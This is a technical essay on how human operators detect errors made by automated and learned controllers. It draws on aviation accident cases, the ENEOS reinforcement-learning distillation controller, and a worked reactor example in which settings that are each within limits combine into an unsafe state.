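When position, flow and heat balance all agree, the operator has good evidence that the valve, the pipework and the instruments are working. They would also agree if a learned controller had wrongly set the target to 70 °C during a run of the hotter grade. The cooling valve would be where the controller had put it, the coolant flow would match the opening, and the coolant would be removing the right amount of heat for a reactor at 70 °C. The operator could conclude that the equipment had carried out the command, but would still not know whether the command was right.

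## How well people notice errors in automation they supervise

If the instruments cannot show whether a command was right, the operator has to judge the controller. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that people are badly placed to do this. The paper is mainly about process plants, where designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. In practice, the operator watches the automation and takes over when it fails.

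Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments published by Mackworth in 1950 as evidence that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm system therefore has to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm system fails. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

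Bainbridge's other objection is that even an attentive operator cannot check each of the computer's decisions as it happens, because companies install the computer to make certain decisions faster than a person can and with more variables taken into account. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how the operator should know which of them to accept. An engineer can check a PID controller's output by hand, but a learned controller may have no rule that anyone could follow that way.

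### Losing the skill to take over

Noticing a fault is only useful if the operator can then run the process. Bainbridge describes how experienced operators move a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while beginners overshoot and make it swing above and below the target. The skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a controller may perform like a beginner when it fails. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is the original fault or their own clumsy control.

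An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge reports that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. In the example reactor, learning this would take at least the 15 minutes the operator is allowed after the 95 °C alarm, although an operator who only has to stop the feed may not need to know it all.

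Bainbridge was also concerned about the next generation of operators. Those supervising automated plants in the early 1980s had once run them by hand and still relied on that experience, which their successors would never get. The most reliable automation might therefore need the most training, because its operators get the least practice at manual control.

Gawron's 2019 review of research on failure detection, *Is Something Wrong?*, describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier with 30 maritime students. Some used a system that diagnosed faults automatically, and others had to enter values themselves before they got the same advice. Those with the automatic system took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered values solved problems in a more structured way.

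The other study had a better outcome. Researchers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission watched professional crews train on a simulator with computer-based emergency procedures, which retrieved data and worked through the logic of each step. One or two people could run a procedure with the computer. When it failed, the crews went back to paper procedures run by three people, and they coped well. But they were new to the computer system and already knew the paper method. A crew that had always used the computer might have found the change much harder.

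### People who control and people who only watch

Researchers can directly test whether people notice errors less well when they watch a system than when they control it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Kessel and Wickens ran a series of experiments at the University of Illinois in which a cursor had to follow a target moving around a screen. Some participants steered the cursor with a joystick, while others watched an autopilot do it. At unannounced moments, the cursor began to respond differently. For example, a control that had set the cursor's speed might start to set its acceleration. Participants pressed a trigger when they noticed the change.

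Kessel and Wickens (1982) tested 18 people in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*. Those who controlled the cursor noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. People who had first controlled it were also better at watching it later, but practice at watching did not help anyone control it. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens describe an earlier experiment that made the same kind of comparison with 16 people.

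Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, credited the advantage of manual control to feedback from the controller's hand, which has to adapt when the system changes. A plant operator who types in a setpoint feels nothing and so would lose this advantage. However, Gawron describes a follow-up experiment in which participants noticed changes just as well with a joystick that offered no resistance. The benefit also carried over to people who had stopped using the joystick. They had probably learned how the system normally responds, which a plant operator could also learn by running the process.

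Extra tasks affected the two groups differently. Mental arithmetic made the people watching the automation worse at noticing failures, while an extra steering task had that effect on the people controlling the system themselves. A plant operator's side tasks, such as phone calls, paperwork and planning, are more like the arithmetic.

Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility, controlling it fully, partly or not at all. The pilots missed failures only on an axis they were steering by hand, and they took longer to detect failures there than on an axis the autopilot was steering. Gawron favours Rouse's suggestion that controlling a system helps a person notice failures if it gives them clues and leaves them enough attention to use those clues. This could reconcile the conflicting results across studies, because landing by hand takes so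 much attention that the pilot has little left for spotting faults.

By this reasoning, an operator would probably know one slow loop better from running it by hand than from watching it. But running 100 loops by hand would leave the operator too busy to notice much, and no plant could go back to working that way.

### Automation that is usually right

Trust in the automation also affects how closely people watch it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* with 40 people on a computer-based flight simulation. In four 30-minute sessions, the participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions. The system detected only some of them, and the participants had to catch the rest.

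For some participants, the share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant, either high or low. For the others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions the system missed. This gives some support to the idea that people stop checking a system that always behaves the same way.

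How well people noticed malfunctions depended on whether they had other tasks. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, they were very good at it, whether or not the system's reliability varied. This seems to conflict with Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch effectively for more than half an hour, but the sessions lasted only that long, and malfunctions were far more common than in a well-run plant. In any case, few control room operators have only one thing to watch.

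Gawron cites a later summary by Parasuraman and colleagues of a study that used the same kinds of task. People who watched the engines without automation detected 70% of malfunctions, while people who relied on the automation detected fewer than 40%. Pilots who relied on it detected fewer than 60%, so they missed more than four in ten, compared with the one in ten normally assumed in a LOPA. In another experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people detected fewer of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

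In 1996, Muir and Moray found a similar pattern in process control. Their volunteers, who were not plant operators, ran a simulated milk pasteuriser and could leave its pumps on automatic or control them manually. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it did not harm the plant's output. This suggests that a controller with small, visible flaws might get closer supervision than one that rarely errs.

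In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments and ranked systems by how much of the work the automation did, from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions. With more automation, people did better and had less to do as long as it worked, but when it failed, they did worse and knew less about what was going on. The harm was most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, as a learned controller does when it picks its own setpoints.

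Jamieson and Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, have reservations about using such experiments to predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They share the view that simple and complex technologies differ in kind, so a result from a desktop task may not hold in a complex system. Their 2020 study of licensed nuclear operators did not find the expected trade-off. This is a serious objection, because full simulators with professional crews are much closer to real plants. But such studies are small, and failing to find an effect in a few crews is weak evidence that there is none.

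### Sudden faults and slow ones

How well people notice a failure can depend as much on the type of failure as on the person watching. In 1968, Vreuls and colleagues introduced autopilot faults into simulated landings flown by pilots. In one fault, the autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft, and in another, it steered slowly off course at a quarter of a degree a second. Gawron reports that the pilots missed 39 of 216 dead autopilots (18%) but only 5 of 216 drifting ones (2%). Without a caution light, they took an average of 16 seconds to notice a dead autopilot and 7 seconds to notice a drifting one.

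Pilots found it harder to notice an autopilot that did nothing than one that did something wrong. The plant equivalent is a controller that freezes at its last output. Every reading stays where it was until something disturbs the process, so the operator has nothing to notice before then. The caution light reduced the number of misses in the experiment, as an alarm would in a plant.

Some of the pilots who noticed a failure still responded wrongly. They misidentified the failed axis, switched off the wrong one, or disconnected the whole autopilot when only part of it was faulty.

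Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots, who had between 290 and 10,000 flying hours, on four failures that ranged from obvious to hidden. Gawron lists how long the pilots took to recognise or respond to each failure.

| Failure | Fastest, seconds | Slowest, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft rolls at 12 to 15 degrees a second | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| Nose pitches down under runaway trim | 3.6 | 15.8 |
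| Nose drifts at 0.2 degrees a second | 0.3 | 73.7 |
| Attitude indicator drifts slowly | 12.7 | 263 |

The fastest time for the slow pitch drift, 0.3 seconds, is probably a fluke. The nose would have moved by less than a tenth of a degree, so that pilot may have been reacting to something else. The slowest times are more informative. A drifting instrument went unrecognised for more than four minutes, although the pilots were in a simulator and had far fewer readings to watch than a plant operator.

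A safety assessment that used one response time for "autopilot fails" would be wrong for most of these failures. The HAZOP worksheet entry "control loop fails" has the same problem.

### Automation surprise

Sometimes the automation works as designed but does something its supervisor did not expect. Sarter, Woods and Billings called this an automation surprise in a 1997 handbook chapter. They traced it to a gap between what people think an automatic system is set up to do and what it is doing or about to do. Pilots often find out only when the aircraft behaves strangely, because the display of the system's current mode is easy to overlook.

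When automation surprises the person supervising it, the usual explanation is that the person was complacent or inattentive. De Boer and Dekker challenged this in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), using a survey of about 200 airline pilots. They compared that explanation with a sensemaking model, in which people interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation and are surprised when a new observation no longer fits. The pilots' accounts fitted the sensemaking model well.

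If de Boer and Dekker are right, telling operators to pay more attention will not help much. An attentive operator can still interpret a reading to fit a mistaken explanation, as the Texas City crew did with the falling level, and needs a reading that contradicts that explanation. However, the survey could cover only surprises that pilots had noticed and remembered, so it provides little evidence about errors that nobody noticed, which matter most for a safeguard that depends on detection.

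Process plants have automation surprises too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes one at Unit 3 of the Uljin nuclear plant in South Korea, where a software error corrupted data on the control network. Pumps started and valves moved without any command. The operators noticed and dealt with it, and nothing worse happened. This surprise was easy to detect because equipment that starts by itself is hard to dismiss.

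The error was much harder to notice on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. On 25 February 2009, the Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty altimeter indicated that it was already at the runway. The automatic throttle cut the engines to idle, as it is designed to do just before touchdown. The aircraft had joined its descent path late and from above, so the crew wanted to lose height and speed anyway and expected the engines to be at idle.

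The speed did not fall below its target until the aircraft was below about 750 feet. A stall warning sounded at roughly 460 feet, and the crew could not recover in time. Nine people died. Three pilots were in the cockpit, one of them specifically as an additional observer. For most of the descent, the wrong command had produced the same result as a right one, so they had little to notice.

### A safety assessment that relied on pilots

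Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX relied partly on people detecting failures. A new function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The original design used one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could trigger MCAS.

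Boeing assumed in its assessment that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and counter it. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, Boeing used a typical reaction time of about four seconds. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, so the stabiliser would have moved about one degree by the time the pilots responded. Boeing noted in its own records that a reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic.

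Because Boeing assumed that pilots would deal with a false activation, it gave the hazard a rating below the most severe ones, and this rating called for less protection. Something similar happens in a LOPA when analysts credit an operator's response and conclude that the plant needs fewer other safeguards.

Pilots also had a reason to overlook the movement. On earlier 737s, another automatic function, called speed trim, already moved the stabiliser during manual flight and turned a wheel beside the pilots, so a turning wheel shortly after take-off was routine. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia experienced repeated false activations. They eventually switched off the electric trim and completed the flight with a third pilot in the cockpit. They had noticed and stopped the fault, but reported it afterwards as speed trim running in the wrong direction.

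The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. The false reading set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. More than 20 times, MCAS pushed the nose down and the captain brought it back up. Neither pilot used the switches that would have stopped MCAS. The aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

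On 10 March 2019, the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines crew, although Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had already told airlines which procedure to follow. The crew detected the failure and knew the procedure, but they cut off the electric trim about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser, nearly nine times as long as Boeing had assumed it would take. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

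The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's assessment in September 2019. The company had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore had one clear problem to solve, without the stall warning and disagreeing displays that the accident crews faced. The chemical plant drills that Bridges reports have a similar weakness, because someone handed the operator a card naming the alarm.

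The board made seven recommendations to the FAA. In several, it asked that safety assessments account for how all the alerts and indications in a cockpit would affect the pilots' response, both on the 737 MAX and on other airliners whose assessments had assumed an immediate, correct reaction. It also wanted tested methods, developed with human-performance specialists, for checking such assumptions, and clearer displays to help pilots decide which failure to deal with first.

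The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 directed the FAA to require that assessments of significant changes to airliner designs use realistic pilot response times. Manufacturers can still credit pilots as a safeguard if they can justify the response time they assume. Similarly, nuclear regulators want evidence that the displays support any manual action a plant relies on.

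Boeing also changed the aircraft so that it depends less on pilots noticing a failure. MCAS now compares two sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It can activate only once per event, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. For a plant, the equivalent would be to limit what a controller can do as well as train people to notice when it fails.

### From the cockpit to the control room

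Chemical companies could reasonably object that control rooms differ from cockpits, because plant operators usually have more time than pilots, work in teams, and receive laboratory results that don't depend on the plant's own instruments.

Time is the most obvious difference. The slowest pilot in Beringer and Harris's experiment took less than four and a half minutes. An operator that slow would still have more than ten minutes left of the 15 available after the reactor's 95 °C alarm. But the pilots were watching one aircraft, and the operator may be watching 100 loops. Extra time helps only if somebody looks again or something new appears. The operators at Texas City had hours but kept filling the tower.

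Teams have a mixed record of noticing errors. The extra pilot on the first Lion Air flight may have helped the crew deal with the fault, but the extra pilot on flight 1951 made no visible difference. Colleagues who look at the same display with the same expectations are likely to make the same mistake. Someone who arrives without those expectations is more useful, which is one reason Swain and Guttmann estimated that a new shift had a much better chance of spotting an abnormal reading. Speaking up also helps, as when the Halden crews tested an instrument that a crew member had questioned.

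A laboratory result is a stronger check because it measures the product itself. If the example reactor ran at the wrong temperature, the product would probably be off specification even though every instrument was correct. If the plant takes a sample every four hours and the analysis takes one hour, an error that affects the product at once would show up one to five hours later. This is far too slow for a stuck cooling valve, but could be quick enough for a fault that takes a day to become dangerous. Someone would still have to trace the bad sample to the controller rather than to the feed or the laboratory.

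A plant operator's task is also harder because failures are rarer. Participants in the experiments met several in an hour or two. If a learned controller makes one dangerous error a year and five operators take turns at the console, each operator would face such an error about once in five years. People in Parasuraman's experiments noticed a smaller share of failures as the automation became more reliable, so the published detection rates may overstate how often operators would catch the errors of a controller this reliable.

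The comparison is also limited by differences in participants' training. The studies by Vreuls, Ephrath and Curry, and Beringer used pilots. Kessel and Wickens used a tracking task that needed no professional knowledge, and Kerstholt and Passenier used students. Moray's display study included professional nuclear operators, but they did not control anything. Reviewers for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission warn that many of the studies they cite used simple simulations and students with little training. They still conclude that faults in automation are "often very difficult to detect", and blame over-reliance and displays that show too little of what the automation is doing.

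Professional operators would probably do better than students at recognising a bad reading, but they may do no better at judging a decision. In one set of nuclear simulator experiments that the Commission cites, 70% of the trained crews' errors were in diagnosing what was going on.

Neither 18% nor 60% should therefore be used in a LOPA as an operator's failure rate. The direction of the findings is more likely to apply to a process plant than the exact figures are. People notice a failure less often if it changes little on the screen, if they have come to trust the automation and if they have other work to do. All three conditions are common in an automated plant, which is a reason to ask for evidence from the site before granting the usual factor of ten. The evidence should be strongest where no alarm sounds.

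None of these experiments had people supervise a learned controller. The closest work in process safety is theoretical. In *Alert of the Second Decision-maker*, Wen (2023) treats the controller as a decision-maker that can conflict with the operator over what they observe, how they interpret it or what they do. Such conflicts typically start with different observations, for instance because a sensor has failed, but Wen also allows for the two interpreting the same reading differently. Wen proposes measuring each conflict as a distance between the operator and the controller, but concedes that human interpretation is difficult to quantify.

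The learned controller's move to 70 °C during a run of the hotter grade could cause a conflict of interpretation only if the operator has a view of what the temperature should be. A new operator on the example reactor would probably question the move, because the written value is 80 °C. After a few months, the same operator may have seen many odd setpoints turn out to be sensible and so be less likely to question this one.

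Suppose the controller makes one unexpected but sound move in every 12-hour shift, and one wrong move a year. That is about 730 sound surprises for each error. Operators could easily fit a ten-minute check into each shift, but they would do about 120 hours of checks for every error they could find. Most people would stop checking long before then and assume that each surprising move was sound. On the evidence available to them, they would be right almost every time.

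## How a learned controller can fail within normal ranges

Since 2022, operators at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, have supervised a learned controller that runs part of a distillation column. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for the company's synthetic rubber. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators used to do the controller's job by hand, adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level in the column steady while using as much waste heat from other processes as possible. Conventional control, including PID, had not fully solved this problem.

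### Four years at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa, the control-system company that supplied the algorithm, introduced the controller in stages. It was first trained on a simulator of the plant, which took only about 30 trials, according to *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article in Chemical Processing by a Yokogawa vice president. Engineers then ran it on past operating data, partly to see what it would have done when problems occurred, and on live data from the column. They also checked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions (Yokogawa, 2022).

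For six months, operators reviewed the controller's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted. The team retrained the controller if they could not easily explain its behaviour or if the energy saving was unclear.

The controller moved the valves itself only after that. Rule-based limits restrict what it can do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic functions that block or stop unsafe operations) remain active. Operators can switch the controller off and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier".

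The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and ended when the plant shut down for scheduled maintenance. Nobody had to take over, and all the product met its specification. Over the following year the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, and the column used about 40% less steam than under manual control. The controller has now run for more than four years without any problems that Sakura attributes to the model.

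This is a good record, but it comes from the companies themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. None of their accounts gives figures for near misses or for how often operators have stopped the controller since the first run. The accounts also conflict on whether the model changed. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same model stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. The four years therefore probably cover more than one version. Even if they covered only one, a controller that caused a serious problem once every four years on average would have more than one chance in three of running that long without one.

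During the 35 days, several operators phoned a member of the production team to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa reports that they are now comfortable with it. Their confidence may be justified, but the record does not show whether they would still question a wrong move.

Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi explains in Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* that staff still have to monitor the plant from the control room, as they do with conventional control. This is fairly easy at the Yokkaichi column, where the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target and a level sensor shows whether it is succeeding. Other processes have hazards that no reading on the operator's screen measures directly.

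### Routes to a within-range failure

A within-range failure is a controller error during which every displayed value stays inside its normal limits. It can happen because the controller meets conditions its training did not cover, because its objective leaves out a hazard, because a sensor gives it a wrong reading, or because the controller compensates for a worsening fault.

Developers can rarely train a controller on a real plant. *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, assumes that they will use a simulator, since plant records contain too little data on conditions such as operation near an equipment limit. Any error in the simulator can become an error in the controller. *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on controlling start-ups and grade changes, calls realistic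 simulation a major challenge. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which tests a controller on a simulated stirred reactor, warns that a mismatch between model and plant can make the learned rule suboptimal. In mild cases, this only wastes energy.

Conditions that look ordinary can still be new to the controller. The Liaison Council's guidelines tell companies to check that raw materials stay within the expected range, and to update the model when equipment or procedures change. A combination of settings can also be new even when each setting is familiar. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a separate AI system at the company's Kawasaki refinery, where a crude distillation unit has 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors to monitor. If each factor had only two possible settings, there would be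 almost 17 million combinations, too many for anyone to check one by one.

One answer is for the system to warn operators when it is operating outside the range it was trained on. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) sets this requirement for a plant-control system from ENEOS and its partner, Preferred Networks. It also calls for the developers to limit how often the system wrongly classifies conditions as within that range, an error that would leave the operator without a warning.

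A learned controller protects only what its training rewards or its limits enforce. Devarakonda, Sun and colleagues (2025) write in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* that the reward can include safety as well as cost. Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute helped develop the Yokkaichi algorithm, calls reward design the key to reinforcement learning. But some hazards are hard to include. In the simulated reactor, for example, the controller's measurements leave out concentration because it is difficult to measure in real time.

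Adding the hazard as a constraint helps but may not be enough. Bloor and colleagues note that the usual method satisfies constraints on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) also lists constraints among the difficulties in live trials at two facilities, where a learned controller cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that designers in those trials could guarantee limits on the controller's own actions but could only predict whether future sensor readings would stay within limits. If no sensor measures the hazard, the operator can't see whether the prediction was right.

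A controller with a sound rule can still take a wrong action if its input is biased. Koelemij (2026), in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, points out that an autonomous system receives only a digital representation of the plant. If that representation is wrong, the system's decisions may be logical but unsafe. Koelemij writes mainly about deliberate tampering, but an ordinary instrument error can have the same effect. This happened with conventional software at St. Lucie, where a wrong flow calculation led the operator to exceed the licensed power.

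A controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, which keeps the process value steady. Wen's simulated controller hid a heater fault for several minutes by making the coolant colder. The same thing could happen more slowly in the example reactor if dirt built up on the cooling surfaces. Over several weeks, the controller might open the cooling valve from 40% to 95% while the temperature stayed at 80 °C. The operator would see a normal temperature, but the valve would have almost no spare capacity.

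An ordinary temperature loop can also hide a fault this way, but the valve position reveals it. A controller that also chooses the temperature and feed can spread the compensation across all three, so that each changes less. Some research aims for this kind of adaptation. For example, Bloor and colleagues describe a method that keeps adjusting the controller's model for changes such as a catalyst losing its activity. This should help production but may also remove the drop in performance that would have prompted someone to inspect the catalyst.

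Faults develop inside normal limits in real plants. The Liaison Council's guidelines describe a power-plant owner whose equipment stopped unexpectedly because of abnormalities that upper and lower limit checks could not detect. The guidelines do not say that a controller had hidden them. For learned controllers, the evidence on all four routes comes from simulations, design guidance and general argument, not from plant accidents. That is weak evidence about how often such failures happen, partly because unrecognised failures produce no incident reports.

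### A cool reactor at full feed

The example reactor shows how a poor objective and gaps in training can combine. Suppose the learned controller's objective is to minimise energy use per cubic metre of feed. The controller's limits match the plant's alarm limits, so it is allowed to set any temperature from 55 to 95 °C and any feed from 1.5 to 11 cubic metres an hour.

The plant is making the hotter grade, at 80 °C with a feed of 10 cubic metres an hour. Over eight hours, the controller lowers the temperature setpoint by 2.5 °C an hour to 60 °C, but leaves the feed at 10. Each value is normal for one of the grades, but the cooler grade, which runs at 60 °C, has a feed of only 2.

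To see why this matters, suppose the reaction is first-order, meaning that its rate is proportional to the amount of unreacted material. In a well-stirred vessel running steadily, the unreacted material entering must equal the amount leaving plus the amount that reacts. This gives:

Unreacted share = 1 / (1 + *kτ*)

Here *k* is the rate constant, which measures how fast the material reacts, and *τ* is the residence time, the average time material spends in the vessel. The residence time is one hour at a feed of 10 and five hours at a feed of 2.

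Suppose *k* is 19 per hour at 80 °C. The unreacted share is then 1/20, or 5%. The rate constant falls as the reactor cools:

*k*₂ / *k*₁ = exp[−(*E*/*R*) × (1/*T*₂ − 1/*T*₁)]

*E* is the activation energy, which determines how strongly the rate depends on temperature. *R* is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin, and the temperatures are in kelvin. With an activation energy of 80 kilojoules per mole, cooling from 80 to 60 °C cuts *k* from 19 to 3.7 per hour. The unreacted share rises to 1/4.7, or 21%.

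That material can still react and release its heat later. Suppose complete reaction of fresh feed would heat the contents by 300 °C if no heat escaped. At full feed the reaction releases about 3,300 kilowatts. The cooling valve in the earlier examples removed only 350 kilowatts, so assume a second, fixed cooling circuit and the cold feed absorb the rest. Both circuits share one water supply, and a trip stops the feed at once if that supply fails.

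After the trip, the temperature rises by the unreacted share times 300 °C.

| | Hotter grade | Cooler grade | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 80 °C | 60 °C | 60 °C |
| Feed, cubic metres an hour | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| *kτ* | 19 | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Unreacted share | 5% | 5% | 21% |
| Temperature after cooling fails | 95 °C | 75 °C | 124 °C |

The trip is enough protection for both grades. But at the settings the controller chose, the contents still pass 120 °C and begin to decompose, even though the trip works as designed. By this calculation, they would reach 120 °C less than five minutes after the water failed and less than a minute after the 95 °C alarm sounded.

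The two grades have almost the same unreacted share because the cooler one reacts more slowly but stays in the vessel five times as long. Records from normal production would therefore contain few examples of a high unreacted share, and a controller trained on them would have little chance to learn that temperature and feed must change together. Its objective would also favour the cooler reactor because less of the material reacts there, which leaves the coolant about 13% less heat to remove if the feed arrives at 20 °C.

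Most of the danger builds up near the end of the eight hours:

| Hours since the start | Temperature | Unreacted share | Temperature after cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | 5% | 95 °C |
| 2 | 75 °C | 7% | 97 °C |
| 4 | 70 °C | 10% | 101 °C |
| 6 | 65 °C | 15% | 110 °C |
| 8 | 60 °C | 21% | 124 °C |

A move to 70 °C would therefore be fairly safe by this measure. The result passes 120 °C only after about seven and a half hours, when the reactor is at about 61 °C. The danger could come sooner if the sensor were biased. For example, if the sensor read 5 °C too high and the controller stopped at a displayed 65 °C, the contents would be at 60 °C.

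The final temperature depends on the chemistry. It would be about 114 °C with an activation energy of 70 kilojoules per mole and about 135 °C with 90. The calculation ignores heat lost from the vessel and any heat from the decomposition. It shows that a pair of normal settings can be unsafe, though some reactors may have no such pair.

Koelemij warns about sequences of actions that are "acceptable in isolation but unsafe in combination". Limits on individual settings do not prevent such sequences. The Liaison Council's guidelines give an example of an AI system that optimises a plant, in which the safety requirement is met by keeping each parameter within its allowable operating range. The example does not require a high level of safety from the AI itself because it assumes that independent systems, such as an emergency shutdown, will keep the plant safe. The guidelines caution that this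 judgement depends on the example's assumptions. At the reactor, the trip is independent and works, but its designer assumed that only about 5% of the material would be unreacted.

A HAZOP could miss the problem for a similar reason. A team that considers "low temperature" might record poor product quality as the consequence, since the known danger is overheating. It would find the hazard only by asking what happens when the temperature is low but the feed is not. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* says that the 2021 edition clarifies how an AI assessment relates to reviews such as HAZOP. That connection matters here because AI specialists may not know about the unreacted material, and process engineers may not know that the controller can choose this combination.

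### What the operator could notice

The table compares the cool reactor with the earlier example in which the cooling valve sticks shut.

| Cue | Cooling valve sticks shut | Cool reactor at full feed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit alarm | Sounds after 30 minutes | No alarm |
| Deviation alarm | Sounds after 10 minutes | No alarm |
| Temperature trend | Rises away from the setpoint | Falls with the setpoint |
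| Valve position against flow | Command of 40%, but no flow | Agree |
| Heat balance | No heat removed through this valve | Heat release down by a sixth after 8 hours |
| Laboratory sample | Too late | Could show 10% unreacted after 5 hours |
| Operator who knows the grades | Sees a temperature above 80 °C | May see that 60 °C does not belong with a feed of 10 |

The limit alarms do not sound because 60 °C is above the low limit of 55 °C and the feed is below its high limit of 11. The deviation alarm stays silent because the ordinary loop is holding its setpoint. A rate-of-change alarm set at 2 °C in five minutes would not sound either, since the temperature falls only about 0.2 °C in that time.

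A state-based alarm would do better. With a low limit of 75 °C for the hotter grade, it would sound after about two hours, more than five hours before the settings became dangerous. The operator would still have to decide whether this move was wrong.

The fall is easy to see on a trend plot. Even an operator who checked the temperature once an hour could distinguish it from normal scatter after two or three hours. But the temperature and its setpoint fall together, as they would in any planned change. The operator also knows that this reactor is dangerous when too hot, so a lower temperature may look safer. If the change began at 6 a.m., the next shift would arrive at 2 p.m. and find the reactor at 60 °C, a temperature they had seen many times before.

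Comparing the cooling valve's position with its flow reveals nothing, because the valve is doing what the controller asked.

A heat balance can reveal the problem, but only late in the change. The operator would have to add the heat removed by both cooling circuits to the heat that warms the feed. This total falls by about a sixth, from about 3,300 kilowatts to 2,700. If the calculation has a standard deviation of 5%, a fall that large should stand out. After four hours, however, the total has fallen by only about 6%, which could easily be measurement error.

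The operator also has to interpret the result correctly. Less heat from the same amount of feed means that more of the feed has not reacted. An operator who thinks of heat as the danger could take the lower figure as a sign of safety.

A laboratory sample would detect the problem more directly. On the four-hourly schedule used earlier, a sample taken at hour 4 would show 10% unreacted material, twice the usual share. The result would arrive at hour 5, about two and a half hours before the settings became dangerous. The sample helps only if the laboratory tests for unreacted feed and someone treats the result as a safety warning. If the plant normally separates and recycles unreacted material, staff might see only a small loss of efficiency.

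An operator who knows both grades could find the error fastest, without calculation, because neither grade uses 60 °C with a feed of 10. But after the controller has made hundreds of surprising moves that turned out well, the operator may not see an unfamiliar pair of settings as a reason to intervene. The operator needs to know why these two settings have to change together.

The failure is therefore detectable, but mainly by someone already thinking about unreacted material. The HAZOP entry "operator notices" gives no reason to expect that the operator will be. The entry would be much more credible if it named the laboratory test, the result that requires action and the person who must act.

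The two failures also differ in timing. A stuck valve heats the reactor towards decomposition, and the operator has up to an hour to stop it. The cool reactor can run for days without harm as long as the water supply works. People have many chances to find the mistake in that time, but no alarm or obvious deadline prompts them to look. If the water then fails, less than five minutes remain. Bridges's rule requires 10 minutes for an operator's response from the control room to count as a safeguard.

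### Conventional controllers can do this too

The same failure could occur without a learned controller. An operator could enter 60 °C and forget to reduce the feed. A conventional optimiser with the same objective and limits could select the same temperature and feed rate, and the unreacted material would be just as dangerous. Koelemij points out more generally that a process responds to its physical and chemical state, regardless of what caused the disturbance.

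This is right about the hazard, but the mistake may be harder to find beforehand with a learned controller. A conventional optimiser usually has a written model and a list of constraints, so an engineer can see that the list contains no limit on unreacted material. With a learned controller, the engineer may have to test it under many combinations of conditions. Operators who type in their own setpoints also know that they have made a change, and usually have a recipe to compare it with. The Yokkaichi team reduced this disadvantage by retraining the model when they could not easily explain its behaviour.

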